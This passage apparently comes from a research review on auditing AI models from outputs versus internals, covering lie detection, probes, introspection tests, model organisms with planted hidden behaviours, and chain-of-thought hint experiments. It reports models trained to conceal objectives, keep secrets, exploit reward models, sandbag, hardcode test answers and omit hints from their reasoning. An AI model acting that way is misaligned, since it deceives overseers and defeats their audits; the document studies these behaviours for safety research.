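For the third task, Goyal and colleagues used four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. A system prompt (instructions that the user does not write) tells the model either to be truthful or to deceive. A user then asks whether a simple statement is true, for example that Bishkek is the name of a city. The auditor sees the question and the reply, but not the system prompt, and has to judge whether the reply is a lie. The next level of access adds eight statistics about the model's token probabilities. Six more levels add the residual stream at different depths, averaged over the reply.

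The table gives the average AUROC for the largest auditors. They trained on 3,000 transcripts except in the last row.

| Model | Reply text | Plus token probabilities | Plus one hidden layer | Plus all six hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 24 billion | 0.798 | 0.883 | 0.961 | 0.989 |
| Gemma, 27 billion | 0.925 | 0.932 | 0.984 | 0.994 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 0.877 | 0.915 | 0.984 | 0.989 |
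| Qwen, 72 billion | 0.855 | 0.884 | 0.996 | 0.998 |
| Average | 0.863 | 0.904 | 0.981 | 0.993 |
| Average with 100 transcripts | 0.698 | 0.727 | 0.924 | 0.941 |

The hidden layer nearest the output gave most of the benefit, except in Mistral, where token probabilities added slightly more. On average, an auditor with this layer and 100 transcripts did better than one with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. An auditor 25 times larger gained at most 0.035.

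These scores probably understate how much the replies reveal. A reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it normally gets right. Someone who could look up the facts about each city could therefore spot nearly every lie from the text. The auditor can't do this, because it receives the text as token counts mixed at random into 128 numbers, and its only information about cities comes from its training transcripts. A better-informed reader might close most of the gap without access to internals.

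The auditors may also have learned to recognise the instruction to deceive rather than the lie itself, because the system prompt affects the activations in the model's hidden layers. When Goyal and colleagues tested the same auditors on other kinds of lie, the average AUROC with full access fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one set, a user who wants to build a weapon asks a multiple-choice question, and the model lies by choosing a different letter from the one it gives in a neutral setting. On these lies the auditors scored 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral, no better than guessing.

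Auditors with access to hidden layers were slightly worse at detecting these multiple-choice lies than auditors with only token probabilities. Across all the new kinds of lie, extra training transcripts lowered the average score of auditors with hidden layers but raised it for those without. These results are consistent with the data-processing inequality, since an ideal auditor could ignore unhelpful information. A trained auditor may overfit to details of the lies in its training set.

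### A language model as auditor

A more capable auditor can learn a lot from outputs. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as an auditor of models that predict stroke patients' outcomes. The models use 25 facts recorded when a patient joined a large clinical trial, such as age, blood pressure and symptoms. Liu and Yang trained four kinds of model, including gradient-boosted trees (a sum of many small decision trees) and neural networks with one or two hidden layers of 8 to 32 units. They trained each kind to predict two outcomes, for eight models in total, and then made three flawed copies of each model.

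GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times without knowing which had flaws. It could write code that invented patients and returned the audited model's predicted risk for them as log-odds, but it could not see the weights. A typical audit took 16 minutes.

| Planted flaw | Audits that found it |
|---|---|
| Predicted risk too low for a subgroup, such as older patients with a certain symptom | 24 of 24 |
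| An established risk factor with its effect reversed | 21 of 24 |
| A sudden step in risk at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay since the stroke | 24 of 24 |

All three misses were on the same model, a logistic regression for death in which Liu and Yang had reversed the effect of a visuospatial disorder. This was the smallest of the reversed effects, originally 0.29 on the log-odds scale, compared with 0.44 to 1.75 for the others. A conventional script found all 24 flaws, but its authors knew which kinds to look for and gave it a list of established risk factors. GPT-6 Astra had no such list, but its prompt named the three kinds of problem. The experiment therefore does not show how well GPT-6 Astra would find a kind of flaw that its prompt didn't name.

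GPT-6 Astra also raised many false or trivial alarms. Of the 1,089 reported problems that Liu and Yang could check, 60 per cent failed a test the researchers had set in advance. Most of these were real but small irregularities, usually steps in models built from steps. But a quarter of the failed reports, or 15 per cent of the 1,089, matched nothing they could find in the model. The ranking was much better, with the planted flaw first in the list in 68 of the 69 successful audits.

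Liu and Yang compared queries with weights by measuring how well the formula GPT-6 Astra wrote to describe each model reproduced that model's predictions. They used R², where 1 is a perfect match. For the two clean neural networks, the average R² was 0.947 with queries alone and 0.951 when GPT-6 Astra could also load the weights.

So the weights hardly improved its description of what these two networks compute. This comparison rests on only six audits with weights, none on a flawed model, so it can't show whether weights help to find flaws. The planted flaws were also not in the networks' weights, because Liu and Yang added them to the output as separate functions. R² measures only how well the formula's outputs match the network's, and as the two |x| networks showed, even a perfect match would not reveal how the network computes them.

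### A model that always answers YES

GPT-6 Astra received exact numbers from the models it audited. A yes-or-no answer can leave out almost all the information such numbers provide, as Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with 600 million weights, a set of premises and a conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. The model answered YES for all 1,200 conclusions, although only half were valid. The other half each contained one edit, such as an added "not", that made them invalid.

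These answers give an observer no information about whether the model distinguishes valid from invalid conclusions. Its logits do. Villuri and colleagues subtracted the logit for NO from the logit for YES to get a margin:

m = logit(YES) − logit(NO)

If the model has to choose between the two words, it answers YES whenever m is above zero. It would therefore answer YES to both a valid conclusion with a margin of 3.5 and an invalid one with a margin of 2.5. In the experiment, a randomly chosen valid conclusion had a higher margin than a randomly chosen invalid one 88.7 per cent of the time, which is an AUROC of 0.887.

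Since the logits still rank the conclusions well, most of the information must have survived every layer and disappeared only at the last step, when choosing a word kept only the sign of the margin. The margins were all positive, averaging 4.6 standard deviations above zero. When Villuri and colleagues moved the threshold from zero to about 2.93, the model's accuracy rose from 50 to 81 per cent. They always tested the threshold on different logical structures from those they used to choose it.

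A probe that read the activations at layer 18 reached an AUROC of 0.964, about 0.08 more than the margin. Two logits were therefore enough to get more than four-fifths of the probe's advantage over guessing. Part of the probe's signal came from the conclusion alone, because an edited sentence can sound implausible, and a probe still scored 0.817 without the premises. But when the edit only swapped the roles of words in the sentence, the score was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them, so the model was using the premises too.

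An observer who sees only text can also do better by changing the prompt. Adding four worked examples raised accuracy to about 81 per cent. The examples moved the average margin very close to zero and largely preserved the ranking, so they had much the same effect as the new threshold. Letting the model reason in writing before answering raised accuracy to 90.2 per cent, about the same as the probe's 89.8. But written reasoning may add new computation, so this result does not show that the model had already worked out those answers internally.

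The probe had a larger advantage on a task that required following moves on a grid. For short paths, the margin scored 0.587 and the probe 0.704. For longer paths, both were close to chance, at 0.538 and 0.581, which suggests that the model had not computed the position in a form that a linear probe could read.

Villuri and colleagues also found that a probe can appear to uncover hidden knowledge even when the visible answer is just as informative. They asked models to write conclusions in their own words, then tried to predict which conclusions were correct. For a model with 4 billion weights, ten simple features of the text, such as its length and completeness, scored 0.947, while a probe of the hidden states scored 0.818.

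### Asking models whether someone has altered them

A model's description of its own computation is another kind of output. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, tested whether eight open-weight models, with 0.5 to 15 billion weights, could detect changes to their activations. Ferrara altered the residual stream at layer 16 in some runs, left it alone in matched sham runs, and asked the model each time whether anything had changed. Without the sham runs, a model that always reported a change would get a perfect score.

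No model reliably distinguished real alterations from sham ones. The largest set of results, 11,216 pairs of real and sham runs from Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, had a combined AUROC of 0.5007, and a statistical test put any advantage over guessing below 0.15 percentage points. There is much less evidence for the other six models, because the test that covered all eight produced only 508 usable pairs. In that test, Qwen2.5-7B always answered that nothing had changed. Mistral-7B reported a change in 95 per cent of its readable answers after a real alteration and in 90 per cent after a sham one.

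The activations did contain the information. Linear probes at layer 16 identified the altered runs with 95.8 per cent accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B and 75.0 per cent in Mistral-7B, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. At the deeper layers Ferrara tried, the probes made no errors on 48 test examples. Ferrara also fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2.5-7B to report such alterations, and it classified all 100 altered and all 100 sham runs correctly, so the test can detect the ability in a model that has it.

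Other outputs were more informative than the yes-or-no report. When asked how sure it was, Qwen2.5-7B gave an average confidence of 0.62 after a real alteration and 0.86 after a sham, which separated the two with an AUROC of 0.647. This was the highest of eight results, and Ferrara did not correct for selecting it. The alterations also changed both models' next-token probabilities, so an observer could get further evidence by comparing those probabilities with the ones from a normal run. The null result covers only what models say when asked, not everything they output.

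Some models often failed to answer in the required format, and did so more often after a real alteration. If such failures count as no evidence of a change, the pooled result is slightly below chance instead of slightly above it. Ferrara also imposed the changes from outside, so a model that cannot report them might still report some of its ordinary reasoning. Larger models might also do better.

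### Comparing small and large models

None of these four studies isolates the effect of size. In Goyal and colleagues' small classifiers, the usefulness of hidden layers depended heavily on the variable being studied. Both sets of classifiers had the same architecture and 808 weights each, but hidden layers barely helped to estimate fairness and helped considerably to detect manipulation. The language models had yet another task, so comparing them with the classifiers would mix the effects of size, task and training.

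The four language models had the same task and auditor design, but the benefit of full access did not consistently rise or fall with model size. With 3,000 transcripts and the largest auditor, the benefit was 0.191 for Mistral and 0.069 for Gemma, the two smallest models, with Llama and Qwen in between. The models come from four companies with different training data and methods, and any of these differences could matter more than the number of weights.

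Villuri and colleagues came closer to a fair comparison by giving the same logic task to three models from one family.

| Measure | 0.6 billion weights | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of free answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy when forced to choose YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| AUROC of the logit margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

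The probe's advantage over the margin shrank from about 0.08 to 0.01 as the models grew. This is evidence against a general rule that larger models reveal less through their outputs, but the task was so easy for the larger models that both measures came close to 1, leaving little room for a gap. The researchers also read activations at different positions, using the answer token for the smallest model and the last token of the question for the larger ones. The gap would appear to widen between 4 and 8 billion weights if probes were compared with free answers instead of the margin. The largest model's free answers were less accurate than the middle one's, mainly because 113 of them contained neither YES nor NO.

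Tools can create apparent differences even between models of similar size. Ferrara's two main models have 7.3 and 7.6 billion weights, but their probe results at layer 16 differed by 21 percentage points. Layer 16 is halfway through Mistral-7B's 32 layers and somewhat further through Qwen2.5-7B's 28. The difference disappeared at deeper layers. The problem is worse when comparing a tiny network with a language model, because researchers can sometimes read the tiny network completely but have only partial tools for the language model. The gap between what outputs and internals reveal may then look larger in the tiny network because its internals are easier to read.

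A fair comparison would use a series of models with the same architecture, training data and training method, differing only in width and depth. Every model would do the same task, and the researchers would need to know the value of the same internal variable in each. They would allow the same kinds of output and number of queries at every size, and put equal effort into questioning the models and tuning the probes. The task would have to be hard enough that the largest model's scores stayed well below 1, yet possible for the smallest. Copies with random weights would show how much a probe could learn from the input alone.

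Even then, the researchers would have to choose whether to give the models equal training or equal accuracy. Larger models usually become more accurate from the same training, so equalising accuracy would mean stopping their training early. The two comparisons could give different answers, and a careful study would report both. Some variables still could not be compared, because a classifier with 808 weights has no counterpart to a language model's recognition that it is being tested.

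## Audits of language models with planted behaviours

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a language model to exploit the reward model, the automatic scorer whose ratings guide part of a model's training, and to conceal this objective. To test auditing methods, they then had four teams investigate the language model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

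Teams in the game used both internal and output-level techniques. *The Model Organism Lottery* by Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) reports that teams identified the objective by inspecting features from a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a vector of activations as a sum of a few features from a long learned list. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept. Other techniques used only text, such as having the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. The number of successful teams therefore doesn't show how much the internals contributed. In a separate 2025 game that Sheshadri and colleagues mention, auditors with only black-box access could not identify models that were deliberately underperforming. Mahran's theorem would predict this result if the models imitated weaker ones well enough.

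Researchers know the right answer in these audits because they planted the behaviour themselves. They take a finished model, train it further (fine-tuning) to instil a behaviour, and check that it shows this behaviour much more often than the original did. They can then mark an auditor's guess as right or wrong, as Liu and Yang did with flaws in small clinical models. They can't do this for an ordinary language model, because nobody has a full list of its behaviours. A model with a planted behaviour is called a model organism, after the flies and mice that biologists study in place of humans.

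The right answer in these audits is usually a fact about what the model does or knows. An auditor who works it out from outputs has learned something about what drives the model's decisions. This contradicts the claim that outputs give no information about internal computation, though the auditor may still not know which layers or neurons are responsible.

### Models that keep a secret

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three families of models to use a piece of knowledge and deny having it. The Taboo models give hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without ever saying it. The gender models answer personal questions as if the user is a woman (or, in another version, a man). The third family receives an instruction in Base64, a standard way of encoding text as letters and digits, and follows the instruction without revealing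 it.

The models usually refuse when asked for the secret directly. An auditor can instead use prefilling, which means writing the beginning of the model's answer, for instance "My secret is:", and letting the model continue. With prefilling, the auditor succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time on the gender and encoded-instruction models. It worked much less often on the Taboo models, because their training had strongly suppressed the secret English word, but asking for the word in another language helped. Prefilling requires no access to the model's internals, although ordinary chat products rarely let users write the model's side of the conversation.

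Internal tools also helped, but less. One was the logit lens, which applies the model's final weight matrix to the residual stream at a middle layer to see which tokens score highest there. Cywiński and colleagues think such tools helped less because a model can refuse without using its secret. On many runs, the secret may therefore be missing from the activations, although the weights still contain it.

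The experiment also showed how planting a behaviour can distort an audit. For an earlier draft, the researchers trained the Taboo and gender models without mixing in unrelated conversations. These models' activations were biased towards the secret, which made tools that examine a model's internals unrealistically effective on the Taboo models. The researchers then retrained both families with ten times as much unrelated chat as secret-related material.

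In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) tested a new internal tool on the same three families. An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as part of its prompt and answers questions about them, such as "What is the secret word in this text?" It learns from about a million examples with known answers, including questions about whether a sentence is positive and which words came just before or after the activations. None of the examples came from a fine-tuned model.

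The oracle named the Taboo word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier internal tool. On the encoded instruction it scored 59 per cent, compared with 52. It matched or beat the best text-only method on two of the three families, but prefilling scored much higher on the encoded instruction.

*Activation Oracles* makes only cautious claims about everyday uses. The oracle could detect from a single activation that a model was inventing an answer, but in an informal test simple prompting also worked well. The oracle often guesses wrong and was not trained to express doubt. It is also a neural network that doesn't show how it reached its answers, so an auditor who relies on it is using one model's outputs to learn about another model's internals.

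### Fifty-six models and one investigator

For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in most conversations. Others appear only in particular contexts. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions. The team trained each behaviour in four ways, making 56 models.

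The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. It then submitted ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each combination of target model and tool 16 times.

| Extra tool | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Text completion, with a helper model | Outputs | 58.0% |
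| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | Outputs | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | Outputs | 51.6% |
| None (ordinary chat) | Outputs | 35.5% |
| Any of the three techniques above, without a helper | Outputs | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, another automated auditor | Outputs | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | Internals | 22.3% |

In text completion, the target continues a piece of plain text outside the usual chat format. The helper is a second language model that writes many openings and returns all the results. Steering adds a vector to the target's activations to shift its replies. The best internal tools were activation oracles and another form of steering. Each beat ordinary chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours, but no internal tool did as well as the text-based techniques with a helper.

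Ordinary chat alone revealed the hidden behaviour in more than a third of runs, even though the models rarely disclosed it outright. The investigator was allowed ten guesses, so a generic guess such as flattery would sometimes be right by luck. But the investigator also identified a more specific behaviour, withholding information when users might harm animals, in 60 of 64 runs, which luck can hardly explain.

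The best tool depended on the behaviour. One model is sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. In one version of this model, ordinary chat exposed the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs, sparse autoencoders in 8, activation oracles in 14, and prefilling with a helper in 15. No internal tool helped with the model that favours Anthropic's researchers. But when this model had to write the user's messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

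The results depended heavily on how the models were trained. Some models learned their behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it, and others from documents that described it. All of them then learned not to confess, either from good examples alone or from both good and bad examples. The table shows the average change in success rate with internal tools, compared with ordinary chat.

| Source of the behaviour | Training against confession | Effect of internal tools |
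|---|---|---|
| Documents | Good examples only | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Good examples only | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Good and bad examples | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Good and bad examples | −3.8 points |

The hardest models to audit had been trained on conversations and on both good and bad examples. No tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points on these models. Text completion with a helper worked especially well on models trained on documents, probably because it resembles their training. Its success rates on those models were above 80 per cent.

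The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, did not always use its tools well. It never tried text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered that tool without a helper. Steering towards honesty led some models to admit to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads. On a model that cheats at programming problems by hardcoding the expected test results, a sparse autoencoder found features related to the format of such problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and expect it may narrow as agents improve.

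### Honest, absent and misleading explanations

How much questioning reveals varies between the models in AuditBench. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled this directly in *Pando*. They fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, to make yes-or-no decisions from ten facts using a hidden rule that depends on only one to four of them. For instance, a model that judges whether a request violates a policy might answer yes if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70, regardless of the other seven facts.

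A third of the models learned to give a true explanation after each answer. Another third learned to give a false explanation that cites only facts the rule ignores, such as the user's trust score. The rest learned to give only the answer. An auditor (a pair of OpenAI models) saw the target model's answers in ten randomly chosen cases, inferred a rule, and used it to predict the target's answers in 90 other cases. The auditor could also receive one extra source of information about the ten cases.

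| Information besides the ten answers | True explanations | No explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Gradients | 75.8% | 77.9% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| Logit lens | 72.8% | 74.6% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7% | 73.3% | 75.5% |

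Asking a model to explain itself works better than any internal tool if the explanation is honest, but leaves the auditor slightly worse off than having only the answers if it is false. When explanations were absent or false, gradients and a related method called relevance patching added roughly 3 to 5 points. Gradients measure how much a small change to each part of the input would change the model's preference for yes over no. The advantage of relevance patching grew to about 10 points when the auditor saw only three cases instead of ten.

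Zhong and colleagues investigated why the other internal tools added almost nothing. For models that decide whether to buy a car, they calculated how important each fact appeared under each tool. Whether a fact was part of the rule accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in relevance patching scores, but only 2 per cent in logit lens scores. The logit lens scores depended mostly on which fact was being scored, such as the car's colour or brand. They reflected what the model represented about the car, much of which had no effect on the decision.

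Better reasoning from the answers could also replace some of the internal access. Zhong and colleagues wrote a simple program that uses the fact that the rule is a decision tree and takes a vote among trees that fit the ten answers. Without access to internals or explanations, it scored 77.1 per cent on the models that gave no explanation and 78.5 per cent on those that gave false ones. The second figure is almost the same as the score for relevance patching. Part of the apparent shortfall in the outputs was therefore due to how the language-model auditor reasoned from them.

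The paper also proves a limit on how much any internal tool can help an ideal auditor:

increase in accuracy ≤ √(½ · I)

Here I is the information the tool gives about the model's answer to a new case, beyond what the auditor already knows from the case, the earlier answers and the explanation. The formula measures I in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If I is 0.02, the tool can add at most 10 percentage points. If the auditor has already learned everything from an honest explanation, I is zero and the tool can add nothing.

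A recovered Pando rule describes a model's answers, but not necessarily its internal computation. Zhong and colleagues claim only that their models' answers follow a decision tree, not that the models contain one.

### The same behaviour from different training

Szablewski and colleagues found little sign of a consistent pattern in the effects of training, which might have let auditors allow for them. They trained 61 models, each with about a billion weights, to have one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk would show it about equally often, and most showed it at a rate within 6 percentage points of a reference model's.

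The internal tools nevertheless succeeded far more often on some of these models than on others. The ranking of training methods changed with the quirk, the tool and the underlying model, but quirks were often harder to find when researchers mixed them into data from a late stage of the model's original training than when they added them afterwards. Quirks were usually much harder still to find in models that had learned them from another model's transcripts. Mixing quirks into the original training is closer to how an ordinary model would acquire a habit, so internal tools may do worse on naturally acquired behaviours than on most planted ones.

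Careless training can also make tools that examine a model's internals look worse than they are. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined 80 of the Pando models that give no explanations. These had become worse at ordinary conversation, and their written reasoning on maths problems was easy to tell apart from the original model's. They trained 80 replacements with the same rules, using pairs of preferred and rejected answers, which damaged the models less. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models that had regained the most general ability. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that damage to the models caused some of the logit lens's failure in Pando.

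Wang and colleagues planted three biases in a model that answers medical questions. The biases made it favour a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis in women, aggressive treatment for young patients, and low doses for Asian patients. They trained the model only on which answer to choose, so any reasoning it wrote came from its earlier training. Across 163 versions of the model, a text-only auditor did better on those that mentioned the bias more often in their written reasoning (correlation 0.79). All three internal tools helped the auditor find the racial bias, but steering made it worse at finding the age bias.

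### Behaviours that nobody planted

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested tools for examining a model's internals on behaviours that had arisen by themselves. An automated investigator looked for odd responses, mostly to prompts from real conversations, and then edited the prompts to find the cause. For example, Google's Gemma 3 27B was given a short program with a function called randomNum(max, min), and in 26 of 30 attempts it gave the wrong range for the function's results. When the investigator renamed the parameters a and b, the error occurred only once in 30 attempts. The investigator used only the model's outputs to discover that the model had evidently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

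The researchers then gave another language model a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Its predictions were no better with activation oracles, sparse autoencoders or natural language autoencoders (which describe activations in words) than with the conversation alone. This was true for both models they studied in this way, and changing the predictor or its instructions made no difference.

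All three tools had helped in earlier audits of planted behaviours. *Would this change your answer?* attributes the difference to where the cause lies. A Taboo model's activations may contain the concept of gold when nothing in the conversation mentions it, so an auditor can look for a concept that doesn't belong. The cause of the randomNum error is visible in the prompt, and the difficulty is connecting it to the error. The tools usually described both the cause and the behaviour but rarely linked them. When the edit did change the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's descriptions stated the causal link only 0.6 per cent of the time.

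The test favours outputs in one respect, because it includes only behaviours whose causes an investigator can isolate by editing a prompt. The researchers also barred the predictor from changing activations, because that would come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. They regard their result as a warning about harder cases, such as whether a model acted as it did because it suspected it was being tested but didn't say so, a question that no simple edit to the prompt would settle.

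## Experiments on what written reasoning leaves out

Researchers can test whether a model's chain of thought mentions what caused its answer by adding a hint to the question. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch. They then check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

### The hint experiment

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) traces the method to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 added misleading features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The features swayed the models' answers, but the models did not mention them in their explanations. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tried six kinds of hint on two reasoning models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. When reinforcement learning (training by reward) led a model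 to exploit hints more often, the model mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time.

Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models with 7 to 685 billion weights. The questions came from MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. For each question, the procedure was:

1. Ask the question without a hint and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a randomly chosen wrong option.
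3. Keep the case only if the answer has changed to the hinted option.
4. Have another language model judge whether the written reasoning openly relies on the hint.

Suppose a model first answers B to a chemistry question, and Young then adds that a Stanford professor believes the answer is D. If the model now answers C, the case does not count. If it answers D after several lines of chemistry that never mention the professor, the case counts as an omission.

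Young scored 10,276 such switches in two ways. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The second accepted any case with a matching keyword, such as "professor", and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three other models.

| Hint | Reasoning acknowledged it, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | According to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
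| An expert believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The two methods' results differ most for the expert hint. The models almost always mentioned the professor, but they often didn't present the professor's view as a reason for the answer. Whether that counts as an omission depends on whether mentioning the professor is enough.

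The rates for individual models, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4, ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained only about 7 per cent of the variation, and the rates for two models with 32 billion weights each were almost 25 percentage points apart.

The final answers mentioned the hint much less often than the reasoning did. Using keywords alone, Young found the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of the answers shown to the user. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, mentioned the hint in 93 per cent of its chains of thought and in none of its answers. In a similar count of 10,506 cases, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that 55.4 per cent had the hint in the reasoning but not in the answer, and 0.5 per cent had it in the answer but not in the reasoning. An auditor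 who sees only the final answers therefore misses much of what the reasoning reveals.

### Repeats on newer models

Anthropic reported that this test had stopped working on some recent Claude models because they rarely used the hints. Redwood Research checked this on thirty models, including Claude Fable 5 and several versions of GPT-5.6, in *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* (2026). All thirty still followed some wrong hints, although the newer Claude models did so less often than those in the 2025 study. When the hint was a black square printed beside one option, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed it on 24 per cent of the eligible questions where it marked a wrong answer.

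All thirty models also acknowledged wrong hints more often than correct ones, by a median of 34 percentage points. Part of this difference arose because Redwood gave correct hints only on questions that a model had first got wrong, and a model sometimes solves such a question by itself on a second attempt. When Redwood removed every question that the model got right in any of five attempts without a hint, the difference fell to 19 points. Young cites a larger difference from Cornish and Rogers, who found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned 94.6 per cent of harmful hints on logic puzzles and fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones.

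The GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints relatively often and rarely mentioned them. But OpenAI, Google and, for its newest models, Anthropic show outsiders only a summary of the reasoning, so the full reasoning may have mentioned hints that the summary left out.

Scores also depend on the judge. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39 per cent in the 2025 study and 74.8 per cent in Young's, though Young's more explicit hints could explain some of the difference. Redwood found that Claude 3 Opus gave DeepSeek-R1 a score close to the 2025 figure, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored the same transcripts much higher. The rates are therefore more useful for comparing hints or models within one study than for estimating how much a chain of thought omits.

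In all these tests the hint is part of the conversation, but a model working as an agent may find similar information in a file or an email. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies ...*, asked 15 open-weight models about contested issues, such as a county vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and gave them a cue to the user's views. The cue was either a plain summary or raw material such as emails, and it arrived either in the user's message or as a tool result. Among answers that matched the user's views, the researchers counted how many had a chain of thought that recorded a decision to suit the user.

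All 15 models recorded such a decision less often when the cue was raw material, and also when it came from a tool rather than a user message. The difference between user messages and tool results ranged from 8 percentage points in GLM 5.2 to 77 in OLMo 3.1-32B. Among all answers given with a cue, those that matched the user's views with no recorded decision were more common with tool results than with user messages in every model. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed that gap by at most 7 points.

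Some of these decisions may be missing because the model never made them. The researchers gave each scenario two opposite user preferences, so an answer could match one of them even if the model ignored the cue. In each condition, between 43 and 58 per cent of answers matched the user's preference. Gema and colleagues reduced the problem by counting only questions on which the same model took no firm position without a cue, but this does not prove that the cue decided the answer in each case.

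Researchers also disagree about what an omission means. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests confuse an incomplete account with an unfaithful one. A transformer spreads its computation over many components, so any short text about it must omit something. On questions that need several steps of reasoning, many of the chains of thought that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness, including more than half in some models. An unmentioned hint shows that something outside the text influenced the answer, but the steps in the text may have influenced it too.

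### How a model adds 36 and 59

A model's explanation can be wrong even when nobody has tried to mislead it. For Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 when it has to reply in one word. They found two paths that work in parallel:

- One path estimates the size of the sum. It treats the problem as something near 36 plus something near 60, and arrives at a sum near 92.
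- The other path works out the last digit. It combines a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9, and looks up that the sum ends in 5.

The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two paths together give 95.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. The researchers found no carrying in the traced computation, where the tens digit came from the estimate of the sum's size. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own internal method of doing it.

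An intervention supports the claim that the model uses a last-digit path. The feature for adding 6 and 9 is also active when the model predicts the year in a citation of the journal *Polymer*, volume 36, which was published in 1995. The model apparently adds the volume number to 1959, the year before the first volume. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

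The evidence that the model does no carrying at all is weaker. The method traces a "replacement model", in which more readable components only approximate the original's MLPs (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025, *Circuit Tracing*). Anthropic says the method captures only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, so it could have missed a third path.

Studies of other language models describe addition differently. Kantamneni and Tegmark report in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that three mid-sized models place numbers on a helix and add them with a version of the Clock method that Nanda and colleagues found in their small transformer. Goodfire's *A geometric calculator* describes a model that adds on several circles at once. For 6 + 8, a circle with ten positions gives 4, because 14 ends in 4, and a circle with five positions also gives 4, because 14 is 4 more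 than a multiple of 5. Other circles narrow the answer to 14.

Claude's description of its method was misleading, but an outsider without access to its activations could still study its answers to many sums. If the two paths sometimes failed to combine properly, some answers would have the right last digit but be off by exactly ten. That pattern would be evidence against the schoolbook explanation, though other methods could also produce it.

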